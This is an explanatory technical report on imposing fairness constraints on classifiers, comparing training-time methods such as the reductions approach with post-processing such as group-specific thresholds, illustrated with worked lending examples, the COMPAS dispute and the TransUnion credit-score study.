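# Imposing fairness and safety constraints on a model: during training or on its outputs

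## Constraints, and the points at which they can be imposed

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, who waits in jail for trial and which job applicants reach an interview. A model trained only to predict well can still treat groups of people very differently. A lender, a court or a regulator may therefore add a constraint, meaning a requirement on the model's behaviour separate from accuracy, such as equal error rates for men and women. There are two main ways to meet a constraint. In-processing imposes it while the model learns, by changing the training objective or the training procedure. Post-processing changes how the finished model's outputs are used, without changing the model itself. The two methods require different data and different access to the model, and they fail in different ways.

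### A lending decision in numbers

Suppose a lender has 2,000 loan applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups. The group attribute is the characteristic that separates the groups, such as race or sex. The lender uses a predictor, a rule that turns the known facts about a case into a decision or a score. A score is a number that the model gives a case before anyone makes a decision. Ideally, it is the probability of the outcome, here repayment. The lender turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and accepting everyone who scores above it.

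Where the threshold belongs depends on money, since a loan to a defaulter usually costs far more than a missed loan to a good customer. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied American credit scores and set the ratio of those two costs at 82 to 18. Under that ratio a loan pays only if the chance of repayment is above 82%. Suppose the lender here uses the same threshold, and has a crude model that produces just two scores, 0.9 and 0.4. In Group 1, 800 people score 0.9 and 200 score 0.4. In Group 2 the numbers are 400 and 600. The scores are honest probabilities in both groups, so 90% of the people who score 0.9 would repay. The lender accepts all of them and rejects everyone else, with these results:

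| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, would repay (true positives, TP) | 720 | 360 |
| Accepted, would default (false positives, FP) | 80 | 40 |
| Rejected, would have repaid (false negatives, FN) | 80 | 240 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted (true negatives, TN) | 120 | 360 |

The error rates come from this confusion table. The true positive rate is TP / (TP + FN), the share of good borrowers who get a loan. The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of defaulters who get one. In Group 1 the rates are 720/800, or 90%, and 80/200, or 40%. In Group 2 they are 60% and 10%. A person who would repay is therefore much less likely to get a loan in Group 2 than in Group 1, even though the lender applied the same threshold to everyone and never looked at the group attribute.

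A "positive" prediction in lending is favourable to the applicant, but in criminal justice it usually means that a tool has labelled someone high-risk. A false positive in criminal justice is therefore a person wrongly labelled high-risk.

### Four constraints

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 means the lender accepts the applicant, R is the score and A is the group attribute. P(E | C) is the probability of E among people who meet condition C.

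Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The lender violates demographic parity because it approves 80% of applicants in one group and 40% in the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this constraint well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Hardt and colleagues object more generally that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They also object that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates.

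Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Here the rates are 90% and 60%. A perfect predictor always passes. The constraint places no condition on people who would default, and that can be a weakness, because a loan someone cannot repay harms the borrower too. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, mention the damaged credit record and the trouble getting later loans, and give lending as a case for the stricter constraint, equalized odds. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

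P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are only as reliable as the outcome data they use. If the data record arrests but the goal is to predict crimes, error rates that are equal when measured against arrests will still reflect any bias in policing.

Calibration is a constraint on the score, not on the decision. Stated probabilities must match observed frequencies, in each group separately:

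P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 2) = r, for every score r

The example was built to satisfy calibration by group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why this property matters in practice. If a score of 0.9 meant different things in different groups, whoever used the score would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Ordinary training often produces approximate calibration by group, provided the model can tell the groups apart, so imposing it as a constraint tends to change little.

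Few real systems meet a constraint exactly. The constraint violation is the largest remaining gap between groups in the rate that the constraint equalizes. In the example, it is 40 percentage points for demographic parity and 30 for equal opportunity. Published figures are not always comparable, because researchers compute them differently. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, a benchmark of fairness methods, divide each group's rate by the overall rate, which would turn the lender's 40 points into 0.33. A more serious problem affects equalized odds, whose measure Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, print as a sum of signed gaps. With that formula, a group that is 30 points ahead on true positives and 30 behind on false positives gets a violation of zero. Waller and colleagues avoid this cancellation by using absolute values.

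### Why the constraint comes before the method

The lender's score is calibrated, but its error rates differ widely between the groups. Better modelling would not generally remove this conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, future repayers have the same average score in both groups, and so do future defaulters. They proved that a score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning equal shares of people who repay.

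The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, u the average score of its repayers and v the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of repayers, so pu + (1 − p)v = p. Rearranged, for imperfect prediction:

v / (1 − u) = p / (1 − p)

In Group 1, the averages u and v are 0.85 and 0.60, and both sides equal 4. In Group 2, they are 0.70 and 0.45, and both sides equal 1.5. If u and v were the same in both groups, the left side would be the same too, so the base rates would have to be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where u = 1 and v = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the three conditions can hold even approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

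Chouldechova reached a parallel result for decisions. It concerns the positive predictive value (PPV), which in lending is the share of accepted applicants who repay. Counting the false positives in two ways, once from the accepted applicants and once from the defaulters, gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. The lender's PPV is 90% in both groups. With base rates of 80% and 60%, the two error rates then cannot both match, short of a predictor that makes no false positives or a lender that accepts nobody who would repay.

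The equation settled much of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that its errors disadvantaged black defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for black and white defendants. Both claims were numerically correct. In the Florida data that ProPublica released, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The first version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), reported false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% and 48%. Because the base rates differ, a label that is equally reliable for both groups must produce some imbalance in the error rates.

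In that first version, Chouldechova also claimed that a calibrated score always gives equal PPV after thresholding. The 2017 revision corrected this: scores above the threshold can be distributed differently in the two groups, so PPV can differ even when every score is calibrated. Because scores and decisions are distinct, a lender can keep a calibrated score and still make decisions with equal error rates by treating the same score differently in different groups. When base rates differ, however, accepted applicants from one group will then default more often than those from the other.

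Someone has to choose a constraint before it can be imposed, and the choice can be expensive. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the group attribute, to compute how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under different constraints. The lender would keep 99.3% with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with demographic parity. The score was proprietary and could not be retrained, so these figures show the effect of changing decisions alone, on one dataset and with one assumed ratio of losses.

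The choice of fairness criterion also limits which methods can be used. Of the ten methods that Defrance and colleagues compared, several can enforce only demographic parity. One of these is Prejudice Remover, an in-processing method that adds a penalty for unfairness during training.

### Data, training or outputs

Researchers usually sort methods by the point at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some examples more weight so that group and outcome are less strongly linked. In-processing changes the learning itself. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, write its two standard forms as

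minimize L(h; D) subject to Δ(h) ≤ τ, or minimize L(h; D) + λΩ(h)

Here L is the prediction error of a model h on data D. In the first form, Δ is the constraint violation and τ is the largest violation the developer will tolerate. In the second, Ω is a measure of unfairness and λ is the weight it gets in training. Post-processing maps the trained model's outputs to new decisions, for instance by using a separate threshold for each group.

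Most of the published research uses in-processing. Hort and colleagues collected 341 publications up to July 2022 and found 212 that used it, 123 that used pre-processing and 56 that used post-processing, with some papers counted more than once. These counts measure what researchers publish and are weak evidence of what works best. The categories are also not entirely distinct. Waller and colleagues note an "intra-processing" subgroup, which adjusts a finished model using some knowledge of its internal structure, such as the nodes of a decision tree. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for standard information sheets on these methods, lists intra-processing as a fourth location that emerged with research on large language models.

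Pre-processing controls the final decisions only indirectly, through what the model learns from the altered data. The rest of this report compares in-processing and post-processing, which differ on four practical questions.

Access to the training process often determines which methods can be used. In-processing requires the training data, the code and the computing budget to retrain the model. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) adds that many in-processing methods are tied to one type of model. A bank that buys its predictions from a vendor has no access to the training process, but it can still use post-processing. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper behind a widely used toolkit, notes that these methods are easy to apply to existing classifiers without retraining. *BiMi Sheets* notes that most post-processing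 methods for classification require scores, so the bank has more methods to choose from if the vendor supplies scores and not just yes-or-no answers.

Both approaches need labelled data that include the group attribute, at least during development. In-processing needs individual records, while post-processing can use aggregates. For a yes-or-no predictor and two groups, the method of Hardt and colleagues needs only eight numbers, the frequencies of each combination of decision, group and outcome. Even these can be hard to get. Hort and colleagues report that the group attribute is often unavailable in practice. Outcomes can also be missing, since a lender, for example, learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan.

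A model trained under a constraint can make decisions without the group attribute, because it uses the attribute only during training. Post-processing with group-specific thresholds needs the attribute for every applicant at decision time. Defrance and colleagues say that collecting it raises privacy problems and is often infeasible. It may also be unlawful in some settings.

Post-processing has a clear advantage if the constraint may change later. A lender who moves from demographic parity to equal opportunity, or whose regulator tightens the permitted gap, can compute new thresholds from the same scores. With in-processing, the same change normally requires retraining. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023), written from the standpoint of engineering teams, adds that post-processing makes it simple to compare the original and adjusted models side by side on live traffic.

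Developers of language models face the same choice with safety constraints, such as a rule that the model should not give instructions for making a weapon. Safety training changes the model itself, so that it declines to give harmful answers or modifies them. An output filter is a separate check that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it. Access to the model limits the choice here too, since a company that rents a model from its developer can add a filter but usually cannot redo the safety training. The group attribute is mostly irrelevant, because the constraint concerns what an answer contains rather than how two groups of people compare.

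## Adjusting the outputs of a finished model

The 2016 paper that proposed equal opportunity also gave a way to achieve it, or equalized odds, without retraining the model. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this procedure as a standard tool for enforcing error-rate constraints, often as a first step before pursuing other goals.

The procedure of Hardt and colleagues builds a derived predictor, a decision rule that uses only the model's output and the group attribute, and may also randomize. Two applicants from the same group with the same output therefore have the same odds of acceptance. A developer needs data that link outputs, groups and outcomes to fit the rule, but only a person's output and group to apply it.

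### When the model gives only yes or no

A yes-or-no model sorts people into predicted positives and predicted negatives. With two groups that makes four kinds of people, so a derived predictor consists of just four probabilities. Let p₁(g) be the chance of accepting a predicted positive from group g, and p₀(g) the chance of accepting a predicted negative. If the model's own rates in the group are FPR(g) and TPR(g), the adjusted rates are

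FPR′(g) = p₁(g) × FPR(g) + p₀(g) × (1 − FPR(g))

TPR′(g) = p₁(g) × TPR(g) + p₀(g) × (1 − TPR(g))

Each choice of probabilities gives the group a point (FPR′, TPR′) on a plane. Rejecting everyone gives (0, 0) and accepting everyone gives (1, 1). Keeping the model's decisions gives (FPR, TPR), and reversing all of them gives (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). Hardt and colleagues showed that derived predictors can reach exactly the points within the quadrilateral that has these four corners.

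Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same point, which must therefore lie in both quadrilaterals. The developer looks for the cheapest one. If c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative, the task is to

minimize the sum over groups of c_FP × P(Y = 0, g) × FPR′(g) + c_FN × P(Y = 1, g) × (1 − TPR′(g))

subject to FPR′(1) = FPR′(2), TPR′(1) = TPR′(2), and all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

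The adjusted rates are linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly. For equal opportunity, the developer drops the condition on false positive rates. Each group beyond the second adds two probabilities. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, point out that the program can have several optimal solutions, for instance when exactly half the population is positive. Two developers with the same data could then get different but equally accurate rules.

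Consider a case in which half of each group is positive and both kinds of error cost the same. The model's false and true positive rates are (0.2, 0.8) in group A and (0.2, 0.6) in group B. Group B's quadrilateral lies entirely inside group A's, so the common point has to be one that B can reach. The best of these is B's existing point, (0.2, 0.6). Group B keeps its decisions, and group A has to move down to the same point:

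0.2 × p₁ + 0.8 × p₀ = 0.2

0.8 × p₁ + 0.2 × p₀ = 0.6

The solution is p₁ = 11/15 and p₀ = 1/15. The rule randomly accepts about 73% of A's predicted positives and 7% of its predicted negatives. A's error rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3, while B's stays at 0.3. If group A has 1,000 members, 500 of them positive, the original model accepts 400 of those 500 and the adjusted rule accepts 300 on average. Making A worse off without benefiting B is known as levelling down.

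The lender from the previous section is in a worse position. Its false and true positive rates were (0.4, 0.9) in Group 1 and (0.1, 0.6) in Group 2. Neither point lies in the other group's quadrilateral, so the rates have to change in both groups. Under the 82-to-18 cost ratio, the best common point is (4/13, 9/13), or about 31% and 69%. To reach it, the lender grants only 10 in 13 of the loans it would have approved in Group 1 and approves 3 in 13 of the Group 2 applicants it would have rejected. Only 40% of those rejected applicants would repay, far below the 82% at which a loan breaks even. If a repaid loan earns 18 units and a default loses 82, profit falls from 9,600 units to about 2,300.

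### When the model gives scores

Much of that loss comes from working with yes-or-no decisions. A score with many values gives the developer more points to choose from, because each threshold produces its own false positive rate and true positive rate. Plotting the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from near (0, 0) for strict thresholds to near (1, 1) for lenient ones. Random guessing would give the diagonal between those corners. The score predicts better for a group whose curve is higher.

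Hardt and colleagues draw a separate ROC curve for each group. A rule can also reach points off the curve by choosing between two thresholds at random. If it applies one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, its error rates fall on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the curve. The achievable region for each group is therefore the convex hull of its curve, meaning the curve and everything on straight lines between its points. This region replaces the earlier quadrilateral.

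A randomized threshold rule gives each group a lower and an upper threshold. It accepts everyone above the upper threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one, and accepts people in between with a fixed probability. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same true and false positive rates. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can reach is therefore set by the group with the lowest ROC curve, so the group for which the score predicts worst at that rate limits accuracy for everyone.

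### Why equalized odds usually needs chance

Equal opportunity requires groups to have the same true positive rate, but their false positive rates can differ. A continuous ROC curve passes through every true positive rate from 0 to 1, so each group has a threshold that achieves whatever common rate the developer picks, without randomization. Hardt and colleagues showed that the expected loss is a convex function of that rate, so a computer can find the best rate by ternary search, which compares the loss at two points inside the current range and discards a third of the range at each step.

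The argument assumes a continuous curve, but real scores have gaps. The lender's model has only two score values, so even equal opportunity requires some random decisions. The solution with the lowest loss grants loans to a random two thirds of the Group 1 applicants who score 0.9, which lowers that group's true positive rate to 60%. With finer scores, chance plays a very small role. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that implements the 2016 method, gives an example that predicts hospital readmissions and requires equal true positive rates for men and women. For men, the fitted rule predicts readmission above a score of 0.104, and between 0.099 and 0.104 it does so with a probability of 0.002.

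Equalized odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Thresholds alone can achieve this only where all the groups' ROC curves cross. The curves may cross only at the two ends, where the rule accepts everyone or no one, and a crossing elsewhere may be a poor trade-off between the two kinds of error. The developer therefore usually has to move the better-predicted groups to a point below their own curves, which requires randomizing some decisions. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) reports an experiment in which a deterministic classifier tuned for the smallest possible violation of equalized odds still had a violation of 0.34, while a randomized one with similar accuracy got down to 0.03.

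Predictions can depend heavily on chance. When Fairlearn's example switches to equalized odds across racial groups, the fitted rule ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients and predicts readmission for them with a probability of 0.511. The share is 31.1% for Hispanic patients and 7.1% for white patients. The curve for Asian patients lies above all the others, so the rule must discard the most information about them.

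People may reasonably object to decisions made this way. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) notes that when the probabilities differ between groups, a person in one group cannot get the odds that people in another group get. Fairlearn's guide warns that a random chance of a positive prediction is unacceptable in some settings, and that separate thresholds may count as unlawful discrimination. Several pairs of thresholds often give the same error rates, so a developer can limit how many people are affected by choosing the pair with the fewest people in between, as Hardt and colleagues did in their credit study.

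### The credit-score study

The 301,536 scores in that study were TransUnion TransRisk scores, which range from 300 to 850, and the racial groups were Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. The study counted people as defaulters if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, which corresponded to a default rate of 18% by this definition and therefore a break-even point of 82%.

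Hardt and colleagues worked from the distribution of scores in each group, the repayment rate at each score and the size of each group. From these they computed the most profitable thresholds under each rule, and so the profit shares given earlier:

| Rule | What the lender equalizes | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing: each group has its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
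| Race-blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters who qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters who qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The share of all applicants who qualify | 69.8% |

Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, black applicants who would not default found it much harder to qualify than others did. Demographic parity reversed this. Equal opportunity removed the difference and cost less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

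Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the groups' ROC curves differ. The score predicted default best for white applicants. Equal opportunity lets the lender keep using that accuracy, but equalized odds requires it to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults are hardest to predict. Lending also becomes more cautious, so non-defaulters in all groups find it slightly harder to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear the cost of poor prediction, as both constraints do, because the lender can reduce that cost by collecting better data and applicants cannot. They advise developers to try better features and more data first, and to adjust outputs only when that is no longer an option.

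The percentages depend on how the study defined default. Borrowers whose score meant an 18% chance of defaulting on any account had only about a 2% chance of defaulting on an individual new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the broader definition because it shows the difference between the two constraints more clearly. A lender that counted only defaults on its own loans could get quite different figures.

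### Allowing a small gap

Exact equality is a demanding target, and few laws or policies ask for it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, extended the method so that the developer can choose a permitted gap r. Each group now gets its own point (FPR′, TPR′), which must lie in the region that the group's score can reach. The cost to minimize is the same as before, but the equalities become

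|FPR′(a) − FPR′(b)| ≤ r and |TPR′(a) − TPR′(b)| ≤ r, for every pair of groups a and b

Setting r = 0 gives ordinary equalized odds. If r is large enough, the constraint has no effect, and each group gets its most profitable threshold. The problem is still a linear program, because linear inequalities can describe a convex region with straight edges.

Allowing a small gap r between the groups' points can remove most or all of the randomization. Under exact equality, a better-predicted group has to sit at a point below its own curve, which requires randomized decisions. Once the points may differ, each group can move back towards its own curve. If the curves run close together near the best point, a small gap is enough for every group to reach its curve, where an ordinary threshold is sufficient. Cruz and Hardt show an example in which r = 0.05 is enough.

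Suppose groups A and B are the same size and r is 0.05. B stays at (0.2, 0.6), and the best point for A is now (0.1625, 0.65), on the edge of A's region. A's error rate is about 0.256, compared with 0.3 under exact equality, so allowing a difference of five percentage points recovers almost half of A's loss. The rule no longer accepts any of A's predicted negatives at random, but it accepts a random 13 in 16 of A's predicted positives. It needs this randomness only because the model gives yes-or-no answers. If the model had a score whose ROC curve passed through the new point, a single threshold would be enough.

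Developers should check what their software supports. Fairlearn added a tolerance setting in version 0.13.0, but according to its reference page, the setting does not work for equalized odds. Under that constraint, Fairlearn can also maximize only accuracy or balanced accuracy, so a lender cannot enter a cost ratio such as 82 to 18. Cruz and Hardt's package, error_parity, accepts both a tolerance and separate costs for the two kinds of error. By default it applies the tolerance to the larger of the two gaps. According to its *Core concepts* page, a developer can apply the tolerance to the sum of the gaps instead, which changes what a given value means.

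*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) extends the idea to several constraints at once, each with its own permitted gap. One of them is equal positive predictive value, which is a ratio and so does not fit directly into a linear program. Jiang and Dobriban therefore fix a target value, require every group to be within half the permitted gap of it, and solve the resulting linear program. They repeat this over a grid of target values and keep the best answer. Among the rules that produce the chosen error rates, they pick the one that changes the fewest of the model's original decisions. On the COMPAS data and a census income dataset, this approach approximately met demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive value together while changing few decisions. The impossibility results in the previous section allow such approximate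 solutions when the permitted gaps are wide enough. Jiang and Dobriban also found that estimating the thresholds from small samples can be very sensitive to noise.

### Fitting the rule and checking it

The first practical rule is to fit the thresholds on cases the model did not train on. A model usually looks more accurate on its training data than it is, and the distortion can differ between groups, so thresholds fitted there may not equalize anything on new cases. Cruz and Hardt trained their models on 60% of each dataset, fitted the thresholds on another 20% and measured the results on the last 20%. By default, a single Fairlearn command trains the model and fits the thresholds on the same data. A developer can separate the two steps by training the model first, switching on the "prefit" option and supplying fresh cases for the thresholds.

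Separate data has a theoretical advantage too. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on the gap that remains after a correction is fitted on fresh data. The limit does not grow with the model's complexity, because the correction has only four numbers to estimate. It depends on the number of records in the rarest combination of group and outcome, such as defaulters in a small minority, so a million records help little if only 50 belong to that combination. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) derives a similar bound, in which the extra violation on new data grows as the group's share of the population shrinks.

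Exact equality between groups in a sample means little. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, one group has two positive cases and another has three. A deterministic rule can have a true positive rate of 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates match only if the rule accepts all the positives or none of them. Even if the rates match exactly in a large sample, they almost certainly differ somewhat in the population.

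*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) measured how large that gap can be by running the 2016 method on two kinds of synthetic data, with 1,000 cases per run. On new cases, the average gap in true positive rates was about 6 percentage points for both. In the worst 5% of runs, it exceeded 14.6 points for one kind of data and 8 points for the other. Accuracy was only 47% and 38%, respectively. The test was hard because the data were designed to have unusually extreme values. Still, a developer who reports "equalized odds satisfied" from 1,000 cases could easily be wrong by several points.

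Li and colleagues proposed an alternative for small samples. The developer chooses a permitted gap and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. The method lists the pairs of thresholds that keep the risk below that level, whatever the distribution of the data, and then picks the most accurate pair. It needs a minimum number of cases, which their formulas give. For a 5% risk the numbers are:

| Constraint | What the developer must count | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 5 points |
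|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | People in each group | 36 | 72 |
| Equal opportunity | Positive cases in each group | 36 | 72 |
| Equalized odds | Positive cases and negative cases in each group, separately | 42 | 86 |

These are minimums. With so few cases, the only thresholds certain to pass may be so high that the rule accepts almost no one. Showing that a rule is close to equal takes far more data. Woodworth and colleagues give a test that distinguishes a rule with no gap from one with a gap of at least α. If α is 10 points, the permitted risk of error is 5% and the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up 5% of the population, their formula gives a sample size of about 207,000 cases. Halving α quadruples the sample size. The formula covers the worst case, and a smaller sample is often enough, but a check on a few hundred people cannot establish a gap of one or two points.

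Errors in the recorded group attribute are another risk. Awasthi and colleagues studied the case where the fitting data contain wrong group labels but the labels at decision time are correct. In this case, the adjusted rule is never more unequal than the original model if two conditions hold. First, for people with the same true group and outcome, the labelling errors must be unrelated to the model's predictions. Second, among people with the same outcome, the two groups' labelling error rates must add up to no more than 100%, with neither group entirely mislabelled. If either condition fails, the adjustment can make the gap larger. The first condition is the main concern when a developer guesses the group from data that the model also uses, such as a postcode.

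To check the finished rule, the developer should apply it to test data not used in training or fitting, and report each group's true and false positive rates before and after the adjustment. Reporting only the gap is not enough, because it can close the way it did for groups A and B. The error_parity package calculates the gap expected from the linear program's solution, which the developer can compare with the gap on test data. A large difference suggests that the fitting sample was too small or that the population has changed. The package also computes bootstrap intervals by drawing 200 new samples from the test cases, with replacement, and reporting the range that contains 95% of the results. If the top of that range is above the permitted gap, the test has not shown that the rule complies.

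The developer can repeat the fitting step as new outcomes arrive, though a lender may have to wait a year or two to learn who defaulted.

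## Building the constraint into training

In-processing starts from the two objectives given earlier. The developer either minimizes the prediction error L subject to a limit τ on the constraint violation Δ, or adds a penalty for unfairness to the error. The Lagrangian method connects the two by charging a price λ for each unit of violation above the limit:

minimize over models h the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of L(h) + λ × (Δ(h) − τ)

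While a model exceeds the limit, raising the multiplier λ increases the total, so λ rises until the model complies. If the model is within the limit, the best λ is zero and the constraint has no effect. The developer using a penalty method doesn't search for λ but fixes it before training, and learns the size of the violation only afterward.

### Why error rates need a stand-in

Most models learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the objective would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the objective. This does not work for an acceptance rate or an error rate. A small change in the parameters shifts every score slightly, but usually no score crosses the threshold, so the rate stays the same and its derivative is zero. When one does cross, the rate jumps. The developer therefore needs to replace the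 rate with a quantity that changes smoothly.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed one for classifiers such as logistic regression, which draw a boundary and accept everyone on one side of it. Let d(xᵢ) be a person's distance from the boundary, positive on the accepting side. Let zᵢ be the group attribute, coded 0 or 1, and z̄ its average. The stand-in for demographic parity is the covariance between the two:

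(1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ)

Training minimizes the usual loss while keeping this number between −c and c. The covariance is convex in the parameters, so standard software can solve the problem reliably. Zafar and colleagues also reversed the problem by minimizing the covariance while letting the loss grow by at most a chosen percentage. They designed this version for the "business necessity" clause in American discrimination law, which lets an employer justify some disparity by performance but requires the employer to keep it as small as possible.

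The covariance compares only average distances. Suppose four people in one group lie at distances 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in the other at −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, yet the model accepts three people from the first group and one from the second. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) compared several stand-ins with the true gap on a toy dataset and found that the linear one tracked it poorly. The paper proposes tanh(c × max(0, f(x))), where f(x) is positive for accepted people. This function is zero for everyone rejected and levels off for high scores, so a few extreme cases have less influence.

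With neural networks, developers often replace each yes-or-no decision with the model's predicted probability. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) tests an equalized odds penalty of this kind. As printed, the formula divides by the total number of people in a group instead of the number of positives or negatives in it. The lender's Group 1 has 200 defaulters and Group 2 has 400. A model that accepted 40 defaulters from each would incur no penalty for false positives, even though the false positive rates would be 20% and 10%.

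### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn constrained training into a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted examples. The developer can use any learning algorithm that accepts weights. The method is a game between a learner, who chooses models, and a second player, who sets a price on each constraint. For demographic parity with two groups there are four constraints, because each group's acceptance rate may be neither too far above the overall rate nor too far below it. The procedure runs as follows:

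1. Give every constraint the same price.
2. Convert the prices into a cost of accepting and a cost of rejecting each person, and train a model that minimizes the total cost.
3. Measure by how much the model exceeds, or stays within, each limit.
4. Add that amount, multiplied by a learning rate η, to a running total θₖ for each constraint k. Set the new price to B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), where B caps the sum of all prices.
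5. Repeat from step 2, and stop when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from their average choice so far.

The result is a mixture of all the models trained along the way. For each new case, the system picks one of them at random and uses its decision.

For step 2, rejecting someone costs 1 if they would repay and 0 otherwise. Accepting them costs 1 if they would default and 0 otherwise, plus an adjustment for their group:

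δₐ = λₐ / pₐ − (sum of λ over all groups)

Here pₐ is the group's share of the population, and λₐ is the penalty weight for accepting too many of its members minus the penalty weight for accepting too few.

### One round in numbers

In the lender example, each group's acceptance rate among the 2,000 applicants must be within 5 percentage points of the overall rate. We set B = 1 and η = 2, count both kinds of error equally, and let the model use the group attribute. In the first round, the weights on the constraints cancel out, so the learner produces the ordinary model, which accepts everyone with a score of 0.9. It accepts 80% of Group 1, 40% of Group 2 and 60% of applicants overall, so each group's rate is 20 points from the overall rate, 15 more than the constraint allows.

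The two violated constraints get θ = 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, and the other two get θ = 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5. The new prices are about 0.275 and 0.123, a difference of 0.151. Dividing by the group share of 0.5 gives an adjustment of +0.30 for Group 1 and −0.30 for Group 2. In the second round, the cheaper decision becomes each person's training label, and the difference between the two costs becomes their weight:

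| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | 1 | 0.30 | Accept | 0.70 |
| Group 1, would default | 0 | 1.30 | Reject | 1.30 |
| Group 2, would repay | 1 | −0.30 | Accept | 1.30 |
| Group 2, would default | 0 | 0.70 | Reject | 0.70 |

With these weights, the best rule accepts Group 1 applicants whose chance of repaying is above 0.65 and Group 2 applicants whose chance is above 0.35. Group 2 applicants with a score of 0.4 now qualify, so the second model accepts 80% of Group 1 and all of Group 2, which is too many. An equal mixture of the two models accepts 80% of Group 1 and 70% of Group 2. The overall rate is then 75%, and both groups are exactly 5 points from it. The error rate rises from 22% to 25%, the lowest that any rule using these scores can reach within the limit. With a small ν, the algorithm would train more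 models before stopping.

The two groups still differ by 10 points because the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* gives the same warning about the version in the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, where the gap between two groups can be twice the number the developer enters.

### What the method guarantees and what it costs

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the mixture's error on new data is close to the lowest possible for the chosen type of model under the constraint. The violation can exceed the limit by up to (1 + 2ν) / B plus a sampling error that depends on the size of each group. A larger B gives a stronger guarantee but raises the theoretical maximum number of rounds. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, that maximum is about 26 million, though the algorithm stops earlier if it passes its stopping test.

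The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not calibration or equal positive predictive value. The costs above work only if the group over which a rate is computed stays fixed. Positive predictive value is computed over the people the model accepts, a group that changes with each new model.

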